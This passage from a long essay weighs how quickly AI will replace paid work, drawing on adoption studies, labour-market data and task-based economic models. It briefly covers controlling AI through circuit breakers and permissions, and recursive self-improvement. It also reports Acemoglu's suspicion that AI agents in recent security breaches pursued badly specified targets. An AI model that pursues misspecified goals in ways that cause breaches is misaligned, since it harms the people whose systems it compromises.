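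Epic has since improved the tool, but a better model can still be hard to use. *The Adoption Gap as architecture, not Behavior* cites a 2026 study of the second version at several medical centres. Given a random patient with sepsis and a random patient without it, the new model scored the one with sepsis higher 82% to 92% of the time, but only 13% to 26% of its alerts were correct. This is mostly because few patients have sepsis. Suppose that 5% of patients have it and that a tool catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 15% of everyone else. Out of 1,000 patients, it correctly flags 40 and wrongly flags about 143, so only 22% of its alerts are right, and nurses and doctors have to deal with the false alarms.

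### How far the historical comparison goes

AI may not take as long to adopt as earlier technologies did. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) puts electrification at about 40 years and computerisation at 20, so the delay may be getting shorter. AI also reaches firms through computers and networks they already own. Unlike an electric motor, it can do some of the work of adoption, such as preparing the documents a regulator requires or rewriting the software it has to connect to.

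Some examples also exaggerate the delay. In Chicago Booth Review's *Are We Facing an AI Nightmare?*, the economist Raghuram Rajan notes that automatic telephone exchanges were possible in the 1920s but that the last human operator in the United States was not replaced until the 1980s. We can't tell from this when most operators lost their jobs, which matters far more to a worker. Rajan's other argument seems stronger to me, or at least more general. Customers want reliable service, and established firms have the procedures to provide it even if their technology is older. A start-up built around AI avoids reorganising but still has to earn customers' trust.

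Measures of adoption are ambiguous too. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that this use took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Personal computers had reached 20% of adults three years after the first mass-market model. AI therefore spread faster by number of users, but it may have spread more slowly by hours of use, allowing for the high price of early computers. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, disputes these measures and adds that even slow change can be unlike anything earlier technologies brought about.

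Use has grown a great deal since 2024, but the figures from that year still illustrate a distinction missing from premise 2, between whether people or firms use AI and how much they use it. A lawyer who asks a chatbot one question a week and a firm that has reorganised itself around AI agents both count as users.

### The work that people would keep

Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI. People would specify what they want, monitor and audit the systems, and step in when something goes wrong. Factory work has already changed in this way, from shaping parts by hand to programming robots, watching assembly lines and responding to breakdowns.

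Narayanan and Kapoor think control that relies on a person approving every decision usually fails, because the person starts approving everything automatically or a less careful competitor works faster. They prefer methods from engineering and computer security, such as circuit breakers that stop a system when it crosses a threshold, and permissions that give it access only to what a task requires. They expect people to stay in control mainly because of market forces, supplemented by regulation, since badly controlled AI would make too many costly mistakes.

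They also argue that automation changes which work is valuable. When machines take over a task, its price falls and people move to tasks that machines cannot yet do, including some that do not exist today. AI could therefore automate every task on a list made today without making human labour unnecessary.

This depends on whether machines can also do the controlling. The blogger theahura argues in a reply titled *AI is not a normal technology* (2026) that the whole dispute comes down to whether AI will eventually do everything a human can do, but better. theahura sees no reason to exempt any task, including managing other AI systems, and suggests automating whatever remains by paying enough people to record themselves doing it and training AI on the recordings. If that works for supervision, the new jobs could disappear as the old ones did. theahura also calls it almost tautological that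 no jobs would then be left, but this assumes that AI will be used for everything it can do, and a hospital might still be slow to adopt a system that could run every ward.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor have changed

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), a follow-up published that September, makes a weaker central claim than many readers had assumed, and does not use "normal" to mean mundane or predictable. It argues that a long chain of causes lies between a new ability and its effects on society, and that people can intervene at many points along it. The guide applies this reasoning even to AI that improves its own abilities, because many limits on AI's power lie outside the systems themselves and would remain even if an AI redesigned itself.

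By July 2026, Narayanan had added the condition that the framework holds unless and until there is some discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that produces better AI (Narayanan 2026, *What will be left for us to work on?*). Narayanan takes that possibility seriously but maintains that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. The condition is a real concession, because in 2025 the framework was supposed to cover self-improvement, which is now the leading example of what might end its usefulness.

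Narayanan also described AI as transformative on the scale of the industrial revolution. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan likewise expect AI to be transformative, at a pace set mainly by human and organisational change. They criticise both people who assume that superintelligence will remove every obstacle and those who treat existing institutions as fixed. They see identifying an obstacle, such as a slow clinical trial, as only the start of the analysis, which should go on to look for ways to solve it.

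*Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that "normal" is the wrong word for a view that seems to allow something close to AGI within a few decades. This objection also bears on the three-outcome claim. If AI changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did and people still do a large share of the work, the result is neither mass automation nor the absence of transformative AI. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore describing an intermediate scenario, although the title *AI as Normal Technology* could lead readers to think they expect no transformative AI.

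### Ability in late 2026

The original argument's claims about what AI could not do have held up worst. Narayanan and Kapoor warned that exam results and self-contained coding problems were weak evidence of how well AI could do professional work. AI now often finishes software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?*. About 10,000 AI agents found the computer-checked proof in 88 hours.

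Acemoglu's distinction between easy and hard tasks needs revising for the same reason. According to AI Frontiers, an easy task, such as transcribing audio, has an objective measure of success and a simple link between actions and results. A hard task, such as hiring the right candidate, depends on context, and nobody may know for years whether it was done well. A famous mathematical problem falls between the two, because a computer can check the finished proof but finding it is hard. A proof found by AI is therefore evidence that difficulty alone doesn't stop AI, though AI may still be held back on tasks whose results are hard to check. The economist Anton Korinek treats difficulty as a continuous range and expects AI to gradually master harder tasks.

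Kapoor and colleagues now emphasise the gap between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones. They asked AI agents to carry out open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. Kapoor's team plans to repeat the test with better models. Results from Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (October 2026) are less favourable to the team's view. Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments and interpreted the results on eight open-ended AI research tasks, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn reported that the model used computing power for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task from a group of 24 recruited experts.

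Yet a model that does well on one research task may not do well on a similar one. Baig, Joren and Benton's *TASTE* (August 2026) has models choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and one below it.

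This unevenness, often called jaggedness, matters because a job combines many tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor quote the sociologist Karen Levy on truck drivers, who besides driving also inspect the vehicle, secure the load, keep food cold, make repairs, handle paperwork and talk to customers. Software that drives perfectly on a motorway would not do most of these other tasks. An employer could split the job up and hire fewer people for the remaining tasks, but that requires organising freight differently.

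Google DeepMind is a good test case because few organisations have better access to AI or more staff who know how to use it. In October 2026 the company reported that AI wrote most of its production code but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. It also reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. But the following month Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in recent gains, in an interview reported by The News International.

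The 88% is a share of code changes, so it doesn't measure how much of the work people did. A person's contribution to a change might be a week of design or a one-line instruction. The figure also doesn't show why a person was involved. The AI may have needed help, or the company may have wanted someone to be responsible for the change. Only the second reason would show that the AI was being used for less than it could do. Either way, the programmers were still needed even though the AI wrote most of the code.

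The case for slow effects now rests mainly on slow adoption, because a forecast that AI cannot do difficult intellectual work would already be wrong in mathematics and much of programming. Events have not similarly contradicted the forecast that hospitals, courts and building firms will change slowly.

### Acemoglu's 5% and Gans's replies

The economist Daron Acemoglu, who won a Nobel prize in 2024, expects much smaller effects than Narayanan and Kapoor do. In a July 2026 essay, *Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right*, he predicted that AI could completely replace less than 5% of work over the next ten years. The essay appears in Chinese in Huxiu's *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化* (2026).

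Acemoglu's 2024 paper relied on a similar figure. According to MIT Sloan, Acemoglu used earlier research estimating that AI could replace or assist with nearly 20% of tasks in the American labour market. About a quarter of those, or about 5% of all tasks, would be profitable to hand over within ten years. Multiplying that share by the average cost saving gives the gain in total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labour and capital used to produce it. AI Frontiers puts Acemoglu's result at 0.71% over the decade, which implies an average saving of about 14% on the affected tasks. In June 2026, Acemoglu expected only about 0.55%, according to *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

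The formula can give a small or large forecast depending on its inputs. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* shows that the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used it with different inputs and got a median of about 0.68 percentage points a year, roughly ten times Acemoglu's rate. If half of the exposed tasks became profitable to automate and the saving on each one doubled, Acemoglu's 0.71% would become about 2.8%. AI has become more capable and much cheaper since 2024, and both changes raise the inputs.

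Acemoglu's best historical example of slow adoption is Dragon NaturallySpeaking, a program that could already transcribe speech with 95% accuracy in 1997. After corporate takeovers, a poor match with the market and compatibility problems, ordinary consumers gained almost nothing from it for twenty years. Acemoglu expects AI to face similar trouble with the last stage of turning an ability into a dependable product, and with public acceptance. The essay's claim that AI's achievements in programming are confined to laboratory conditions is weaker, because AI now writes a lot of production code.

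Acemoglu also wants to change what developers build. People learn from a few examples, from trial and error and from each other, while AI finds patterns in enormous amounts of data. Acemoglu would combine these strengths, for instance with a tool that predicts which pupils will struggle and leaves the teaching to the teacher. The Carnegie Endowment groups Acemoglu with Narayanan and Kapoor as "the patient" in the debate about jobs, but their forecasts have different consequences for the three-outcome claim. An economy in which AI had replaced 5% of work and added less than 1% to productivity would count as non-arrival so far, so it would not be a counterexample to the claim.

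*The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026) collects seven questions about AI that Acemoglu posted in October 2026, with the economist Joshua Gans's answer to each. Acemoglu first asked whether the danger was superintelligence or "distorted intelligence". He suspected that AI agents involved in recent security breaches had pursued badly specified targets, and he compared current models to a house of cards that grows more likely to collapse as people demand more from it. Gans replied that a system could be both superintelligent and distorted, which is the traditional worry in AI safety.

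Acemoglu and Gans disagree more sharply about how AI should be used. Acemoglu would confine it to safe domains, somewhat as laboratories confine dangerous pathogens. Gans objects that such limits would have prevented most current uses of AI, shut out start-ups and left experimentation to a few organisations. Gans argues that societies manage flawed people and could learn to manage flawed AI after seeing what goes wrong. That approach suits reversible mistakes, such as a bad tutoring program, better than irreversible ones. Acemoglu also argues that if AI will affect every part of life, citizens, and not only experts, should help decide its direction. On both points, Acemoglu treats the gap between what AI can do and what people use it for as something a society may choose, which premise 2 does not allow for.

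*The Last Ten Per Cent*, by Gans, starts from Dario Amodei's remark in May 2026 that if AI automates 90% of a job, "everyone does the 10 percent of the job". A lawyer who no longer has to review routine documents could spend more time understanding clients and testing strategies, and would provide a better service. Whether as many lawyers keep their jobs depends on demand. If each case takes a tenth of the time, the profession needs ten times as many cases, or much more attention to each one, to employ the same number of lawyers for the same hours.

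### A scenario with automation but no superintelligence

A fictional timeline written in June 2025 describes a "medium" future, its writers' term for one in which AI has large effects but falls short of superintelligence. They called futures in which AI has little effect "low" and those in which superintelligence brings utopia, dystopia or extinction "high". In the timeline, intelligence turns out to require enormous amounts of computing power, so AI stops somewhat below the level of the cleverest people but is still capable enough for most jobs.

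In one scenario, AI agents take over routine office work in 2027, and displaced workers crowd into the trades. Unemployment reaches 6% in the winter of 2026–27, 10% in January 2028 and 15% in February 2029. By then humanoid robots can do almost any physical task, and the American government has introduced a basic income. People spend much of their time with AI-generated videos and artificial friends. The scenario begins with partial automation and ends close to mass automation, which illustrates how AI could replace most workers without being superintelligent.

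Its early predictions about technology were of mixed accuracy. It predicted that a model would pass 50% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, in November 2025, and a Gemini 3 model reached about 45% that month. But the mathematical results of autumn 2026 contradict its prediction that progress on difficult, original problems would become slow and expensive by the winter of 2026–27, with human geniuses far ahead in frontier science.

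The scenario erred in the opposite direction on jobs. In it, hiring for new office and professional jobs has fallen by more than two thirds by the autumn of 2026. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, summarised an argument by the journalist Derek Thompson, who found American unemployment below 5% and rising employment and wages even in occupations that had seemed vulnerable. In November, Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* still started from the premise that there had been no general collapse. The prediction of 6% unemployment could still come true by the spring. So far, AI has become more capable than these writers expected but has changed employment less, which is hard to explain if adoption simply follows capability.

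### Jobs and wages so far

Most employment studies rank occupations by how much AI could affect them, or how much their workers already use it, then compare trends in high- and low-ranking occupations. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* explains that "exposure" covers both tasks that AI could take over and tasks it could help people do. A highly exposed occupation might therefore shrink or grow.

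The clearest sign of harm comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to less exposed occupations since generative AI came into wide use. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such decline. Pay changed little, so employers seem to have adjusted mainly by employing fewer young people. The study used monthly records of millions of workers from ADP, the largest American payroll company, and compared occupations within the same firms so that one company's troubles would not distort the result.

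*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) links surveys of 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces to official records of pay and hours. It covers 11 occupations exposed to AI, including software developers, teachers and journalists, and compares workers who adopted chatbots with those who did not, before and after adoption. It finds no significant effect on earnings or hours and rules out average effects larger than 1%.

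Both results can be right. If firms stopped recruiting graduates but kept their experienced staff, they would produce the American pattern without changing existing workers' pay in a way the Danish study would detect. The two countries also have different labour markets, and both studies predate the present generation of AI agents.

The March 2026 Anthropic study that compared possible with observed use also examined unemployment, using the United States government's monthly household survey. Since late 2022, unemployment had not risen systematically among the most exposed quarter of workers compared with workers who had no exposure. The rate at which young people found jobs in exposed occupations had fallen by about 14%. This fall was barely statistically significant, so it is weak evidence by itself, but it points in the same direction as the payroll data.

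The consultancy PwC was more optimistic, according to de Valence's *Recent Research on AI Effects on Employment and Work*. In June 2025 it concluded from nearly a billion job advertisements in 24 countries and 80 sectors that AI was making workers more valuable. But advertisements show what employers say they want, not whom they hire or dismiss, and industries well placed to use AI may have been doing better for other reasons. A few occupations have already suffered badly. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge substantial job losses among copywriters and translators.

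Taken together, the studies suggest that AI has had little effect on total employment but has probably reduced job openings for young people in occupations exposed to it. They do not show general replacement of workers, and they cannot reliably predict the effects of AI released in the second half of 2026.

### Why small effects fit two different futures

New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they approach a ceiling. The ceiling is very hard to estimate from the early part of the curve. A simple version of the curve is *s*(*t*) = *K* / (1 + *e*^(−*r*(*t* − *m*))), where *s* is the share of work that AI has taken over at time *t*, *K* is the ceiling, *r* sets the speed and *m* is the date at which the share reaches half the ceiling.

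Suppose AI does 1% of all work today and this share is growing at a continuous rate of 50% a year. The share could follow a curve that levels off at 5%, like Acemoglu's forecast, or one that levels off at 80%. These figures are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them.

| | Ceiling of 5% | Ceiling of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Two years ago | 0.33% | 0.37% |
| One year ago | 0.59% | 0.61% |
| Today | 1% | 1% |
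| In five years | 4.3% | 11% |
| In ten years | 5.0% | 53% |

The two histories would look the same in any employment survey, but one leads to a modest adjustment and the other to an economy in which machines do more than half the work.

Job losses may also lag behind the automation of tasks. If people move to the remaining 10% of a job as AI takes over the first 90%, employment could hold steady for years, or even rise because the service has become cheaper. It would fall once AI could do the last few tasks too. Steady employment would therefore be a poor indicator of how soon AI could do the whole job.

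AI Frontiers suggests more informative indicators. If Acemoglu is right about hard tasks, copywriters' wages should fall while those of nurses, teachers and tradespeople hold up. If AI is gradually mastering the harder tasks, that gap should close again, and faster than retraining could explain. Rising AI use in health care and other heavily regulated industries would show that institutional barriers were weakening, while a plateau would suggest that they were holding. In May 2026, use was still below 10% in most sectors and wage gaps between occupations were not narrowing. AI Frontiers concluded that the evidence favoured the sceptics, but people who expect explosive growth had never predicted that it would arrive by 2026.

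## How an economy behaves when part of the work is automated

Employment figures cannot yet show what would happen if machines took over a third or a half of all work, so economists try to work it out with task-based models, which treat economic output as the joint result of many separate tasks. These models assume premise 2, because every task in them goes to whichever person or machine does it most cheaply. They are therefore a good way to check premise 3, that such use of AI removes nearly all paid human work.

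### From tasks to prices

Building a house takes plans, concrete, wiring, permits and much else. People and machines may both be able to do each of these tasks, but at different speeds and costs. An electrician who earns $40 an hour and installs two sockets in that time costs $20 a socket. A robot that rents for $90 an hour and installs three costs $30 a socket, so the electrician keeps the work until robots become cheaper or faster. Korinek and colleagues, whose scenarios for 2030 use a model of this kind, apply a rule that amounts to

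*c* = min(*w* / *a*, *r* / *b*)

where *c* is the cost of the task, *w* the hourly wage and *r* the hourly price of the machine. The letters *a* and *b* stand for how much of the task a person and a machine complete in an hour. Competition between firms then pushes the price of the task down to *c*.

Cheap plans are of limited use to a builder without concrete, though builders can sometimes save on one task by doing more of another. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one task's output can replace another's. If a task becomes 1% cheaper relative to the rest, builders use about σ% more of it relative to the rest. When σ is below 1, the quantity rises by less than the price falls, so the task's share of spending shrinks as it gets cheaper, whereas its share grows when σ is above 1.

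If every task costs 1 at the start, the cost of one unit of output after some costs have changed is

*P* = (Σ *ω* *c*^(1−σ))^(1/(1−σ))

where *ω* is a task's original share of spending and Σ means adding up over all tasks. The task's new share of spending is *ω*(*c*/*P*)^(1−σ).

### Making half of all tasks ten times cheaper

Suppose that people do all the work at first. Machines then take over the tasks that account for half of all spending and do them at a tenth of the cost, while the tasks left to people still cost 1. If σ is 0.5,

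*P* = (0.5 × 0.1^0.5 + 0.5 × 1^0.5)² ≈ 0.43

so a given amount of money buys 1/0.43, or about 2.3 times, as much output as before. If σ is 2, *P* is about 0.18 and the same money buys 5.5 times as much.

| σ | Gain in output per unit of cost | Ceiling if the machines' tasks became free | Human tasks' share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.1 times | 2.7 times | 83% |
| 0.5 | 2.3 times | 4 times | 76% |
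| 1 | 3.2 times | none | 50% |
| 2 | 5.5 times | none | 9% |

At σ = 0.5, a further tenfold fall in the machines' costs raises the gain only from 2.3 to 3.3, and another raises it to 3.8. The gain can never exceed 4, because output still requires the human tasks, which cost as much as before and take up a growing share of the budget. At σ = 2, customers switch to what the machines produce, and the gain has no upper limit.

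If total spending stayed the same in money terms, total wages would buy about 1.75 times as much as before when σ is 0.5, but only half as much when σ is 2.

The value of σ alone doesn't determine what happens to wages, because the example holds fixed several things that would change in a real economy. It assumes that human tasks still cost 1 however many displaced people compete to do them, that machines are available in any number at the same price, that nobody invents new tasks, and that machines take over no more of the existing ones. With σ at 0.5 and total spending unchanged, employers would need 24% fewer hours of human work, so either spending would have to grow or some people would be out of work until wages fell.

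σ is also hard to measure. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5, which comes from an estimate for three broad groups of occupations, but they acknowledge that other estimates exceed 1. Jones and Tonetti (2026) use 0.3 in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, based on studies of how easily capital (such as machines, buildings and software) replaces labour. Those studies mostly find values between 0.3 and 0.7, which should be an upper limit for σ because they include the effect of firms automating more tasks when wages rise.

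Jones and Tonetti also note that computing power has grown enormously since 2000, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0%. An elasticity σ below 1 would produce this pattern. But the evidence comes from computers used while people still did most of the thinking, and σ could be higher where customers can choose between an AI and a person for the same job.

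### Three scenarios for 2030

In their September 2026 paper for the Anthropic Institute, Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios. The modest scenario is slightly above Acemoglu's forecast, and the substantial one is similar to Goldman Sachs's 2023 forecast. Only the extreme scenario goes well beyond what banks and consultancies have predicted.

The model divides American workers into two groups. The first works in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work), which employ 62% of workers and are the only ones AI affects. The second is everyone else, including construction workers, cleaners and drivers. The split is crude because it groups nurses and schoolteachers with programmers and assumes everyone in a group earns the same wage.

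The scenarios differ mainly in five inputs for 2030:

| Input | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks within AI's reach, by share of wages | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work actually done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where people or firms use AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for every 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |

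Multiplying the top two rows gives the share of all work done with AI, which is 4%, 12% and 30%. In mid-2026 it was about 1.4%, according to an estimate that combines records of Claude use with surveys of firms. The 2030 figures are assumptions. The last row has some basis in history. In the United States, new tasks roughly kept pace with automated ones from 1947 to 1987 and were about half as numerous over the next thirty years. The extreme case, in which the economy creates no new tasks, would be a sharp break with that record.

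Productivity rises by roughly labour's share of income times the first three inputs, with the gain expressed as a logarithm. In the extreme case, this approximation gives 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 14%, and the exact solution is 13%. GDP rises by much more, mainly because higher returns lead investors to build 56% more capital.

| Outcome in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
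| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Cognitive wages compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment among all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Electricians and builders do well because σ is below 1. A richer economy needs more of their work, AI cannot do it, and few displaced office workers can quickly learn it. In the extreme case, cognitive workers lose because AI does almost half of their former work and those who remain compete for the rest.

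Workers' total income barely changes in the extreme case. They receive 45% of an economy that is 1.32 times as large, which equals about 59% of the smaller economy, compared with the 60% they would have received without AI. Owners of capital receive practically the whole increase. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined, would restore cognitive workers' income to what it would have been without AI and still leave everyone else more than 20% better off. However, the researchers know of no precedent for transfers on that scale in response to new technology.

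### How far the results depend on capital and wages

Two assumptions that are not about AI itself strongly affect the results for workers. The first is how readily investors supply more capital. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3% for every 1% rise in the price of renting it. Under this assumption, the average wage in the extreme case ends up 10% above its path without AI. It would end up 9% below that path if the capital stock grew by only 1%, and 30% above it if capital were available without limit at the old price. They assume a fairly generous supply because data centres take a year or two to build and attract money from all over the world. A shortage of electricity or chips would make capital harder to supply and wages lower.

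The other assumption is about how fast cognitive wages fall. In the main results, half the gap between the actual wage and the wage that would keep everyone employed closes each year. If wages adjusted at once, cognitive unemployment in the extreme case would be only 2.6%, but cognitive wages would be 42% lower than without AI. If wages hardly moved, they would end up slightly higher than without AI, but 24% of cognitive workers would be unemployed. The headline unemployment figure of nearly one in five therefore depends on the assumed speed of adjustment, though cognitive workers do badly at any speed.

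The labour share that Korinek and colleagues start from may also be too high. They use the conventional figure of 60%, while Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* gives a record low of 53% for the second quarter of 2026. Part of the difference may come from how statisticians define the labour share.

Leaving out robotics probably matters most, because the workers who do best are the ones robots could replace. If robots learned to wire houses and lay bricks, the 34% rise in other wages could shrink or disappear. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 largely for this reason. They also leave out politics, catastrophes, recessions, financial crises and the possibility that unemployed people spend less and so put others out of work. Axios cites opposition to data centres and demands for a pause in AI development as examples of the missing politics. Korinek and colleagues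 also assume, optimistically, that a programmer who finds work as an electrician earns an electrician's full wage from the first day.

AI contributes surprisingly little to the economy through research. By 2030 the stock of useful ideas in the extreme case is only 0.6% larger than it would otherwise have been, because physical tasks still slow research and new ideas take decades to build on one another. Korinek and colleagues think this is probably a lower bound. Their equations include no feedback from AI-assisted research to better AI, so they cannot produce runaway self-improvement whatever the inputs.

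In 2030, the extreme case looks like an intermediate scenario. AI can do tasks that accounted for half of all wages, which is right at the threshold of Karnofsky's jobs-and-wages test, and the economy is growing faster than at any time since the Second World War. Yet people still do about 70% of the work and earn nearly half of all income. This description applies only to 2030, when the share of work done with AI is still rising fast.

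### Growth held back by the last human tasks

Over longer periods the ceiling in the worked example becomes the main issue. Jones and Tonetti describe tasks as weak links in a chain, since total output can be no larger than the scarcest task allows. Their calculations start from an extreme case, in which machines do some tasks infinitely well and nothing else changes. If those tasks account for a share *s* of spending, output rises by a factor of

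(1/(1−*s*))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2% of American GDP. Producing unlimited amounts of it would raise GDP by about 2% if the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 0.5, and by less than 1% if σ is 0.3. Jones and Tonetti then suppose that AI does half of all paid work, accounting for a third of GDP, infinitely well. GDP then rises by less than a fifth if σ is 0.3, rises by half if σ is 0.5, and more than triples if σ is 0.75. The result depends heavily on σ, and nobody knows its value well.

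The gains also look small because this calculation assumes that nobody changes jobs. For the worked example, the formula gives a ceiling of 2, whereas the price index gave 4. The extra doubling comes from the displaced half of the workforce moving into the tasks that still need people. If displaced workers could also move into such tasks after AI took over a third of GDP, and had the skills and equipment for them, the gain at σ = 0.3 would be nearly 80%. Retraining takes years and some people never manage it, so the lower figure is the better guide to the short run and the higher one to the long run.

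Jones and Tonetti are less pessimistic about past automation than these figures suggest. They argue that the main benefit comes after a task is automated, because machines improve at it faster than people do. They estimate that in American private business since 1950, machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would have been lost.

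These estimates depend on how much work machines had taken over at each date, which no official statistics record. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, which estimated the automated share of tasks at 33% in 1950 and 81% in 2023. They call this measurement "heroic". If automation actually went half as fast, the minimum gap between machines and people nearly disappears, falling from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

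In a March 2026 draft, they use the same history to simulate the future, and they describe the numbers as preliminary. If AI continues the pattern of American business as a whole, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% above its old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040.

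In both versions, long-run growth depends on whether a few tasks can never be automated. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually slows to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which people get better at those tasks. If machines can do every task, growth explodes. In the slower version, someone watching the growth figures could not tell these futures apart for 75 years. Partial automation could therefore last for several generations before complete automation arrived.

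Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects that automation will come earlier than Jones and Tonetti allow. It expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in their fastest case in a later version. The slower simulation is more open to this objection because its speed is based on seventy years in which machines could do very little intellectual work. That period is a poor guide to machines that can do a lot of it. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, sees weak links as the main reason economists forecast so much less growth than people who build AI.

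Weak links could also make AI more dangerous. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that breaking a single link can do great damage to the chain. An AI that was superhuman at programming but ordinary at other tasks would add little to GDP, yet a criminal could use it to attack the financial system. The harm might therefore come well before the large economic gains.

### Wages that rise and then collapse

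*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) shows that wages can fall even when σ is below 1 and some tasks still need workers, contrary to what the worked example might suggest. In its model, tasks differ in complexity, roughly the amount of computing a machine needs to do them, and the level of complexity that machines can handle rises steadily. Automating a task pushes wages up because plentiful machines replace scarce people and output grows, but it also pushes wages down because the displaced workers crowd into the remaining tasks. The first effect is stronger early on, and the second is stronger when few human tasks are left.

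Wages can fall abruptly. In one illustration, there is ten times as much capital as labour, measured by the work each can do, and σ is 0.2. Wages rise to almost seven times their original level by the time machines can do about 83% of tasks, then fall by 85% before that share reaches 91%. Some tasks still require people, but too few to keep labour scarce. Some workers have to do tasks machines can also do, and competition lowers everyone's pay to what a machine earns for the same work.

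The tipping point comes when the automated share of tasks reaches *K*/(*K* + *L*), where *K* is the amount of capital and *L* the amount of labour. It does not depend on σ. Korinek and Suh represent the present economy with 4.6 units of capital per unit of labour, which puts the tipping point at 82%. Wages could therefore collapse while almost a fifth of tasks still needed people.

More capital moves the tipping point further away, so Korinek and Suh describe a race between automation and saving. They simulate several scenarios, all with σ at 0.5. When machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year, investment keeps up and wages rise indefinitely at about their historical pace. When automation is on course to cover every task within twenty years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before full automation. When it is on course to do so within five years, wages collapse after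 about three.

A fourth simulation is the most relevant to the three-outcome claim. In it, AI quickly takes over a large part of all work, but a long tail of tasks stays with people, perhaps for legal or cultural reasons. Wages collapse within a few years, but capital keeps accumulating, and around the ninth year labour becomes scarce again and wages start to grow. Low wages in the fifth year would therefore not show that human work was finished.

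The recovery is not guaranteed. Korinek and Suh add to their model a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, that receives a tenth of all income. Even with slow automation, wages then peak after about ten years and fall to what a machine earns by year twenty-five. The fixed resource makes each additional machine less productive, so investment eventually falls behind automation.

The basic model makes these results more pessimistic than they might otherwise be by assuming that when a machine becomes able to do a task, it does it exactly as well as a person. In the model, automation therefore takes work away from people without making that work much cheaper.

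### When displaced workers gain

Workers have more to hope for if the machines that replace them are far more productive than they are. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) argues this from the history of farming. In the eighteenth century, 80% to 90% of American workers were in agriculture, and now fewer than 2% are. Yet income per worker is about 25 times higher, and the companies that make farm machinery are a tiny part of the economy. By 2001 a combine harvester could process a million pounds of corn in eight hours, and machines that productive made food cheap.

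People spent the money they no longer needed for food on things that remained hard to produce. A pound of corn now costs about ten cents at the farm, while a pound of corn chips costs around four dollars, mostly because people still have to transport, package, store and sell them. If AI made legal documents and software as cheap as corn, spending and wages would similarly move to whatever AI still did badly.

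The argument depends on some of the work still needing people, and on AI being much cheaper than the people it replaces. An AI that was only slightly cheaper would take over the jobs without lowering prices much. In an example based on their substantial scenario, Korinek and colleagues keep AI's reach, use and productivity gain the same, but assume that AI mostly replaces workers and creates no new tasks, that displaced workers struggle to change occupation, and that the supply of capital is limited. GDP is then 7% higher in 2030, but total pay falls by an amount equal to about 4% of GDP. Compensating cognitive workers for their losses would take 84% of the economy's gain.

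Displaced workers also need to be able to move to other jobs. In 1830, English farm labourers rioted against threshing machines, which had taken away their main source of winter work. AI Frontiers notes that areas where other jobs were available had few or no riots. The labourers had also lost access to common land and could not vote, so the machines were only part of their grievance.

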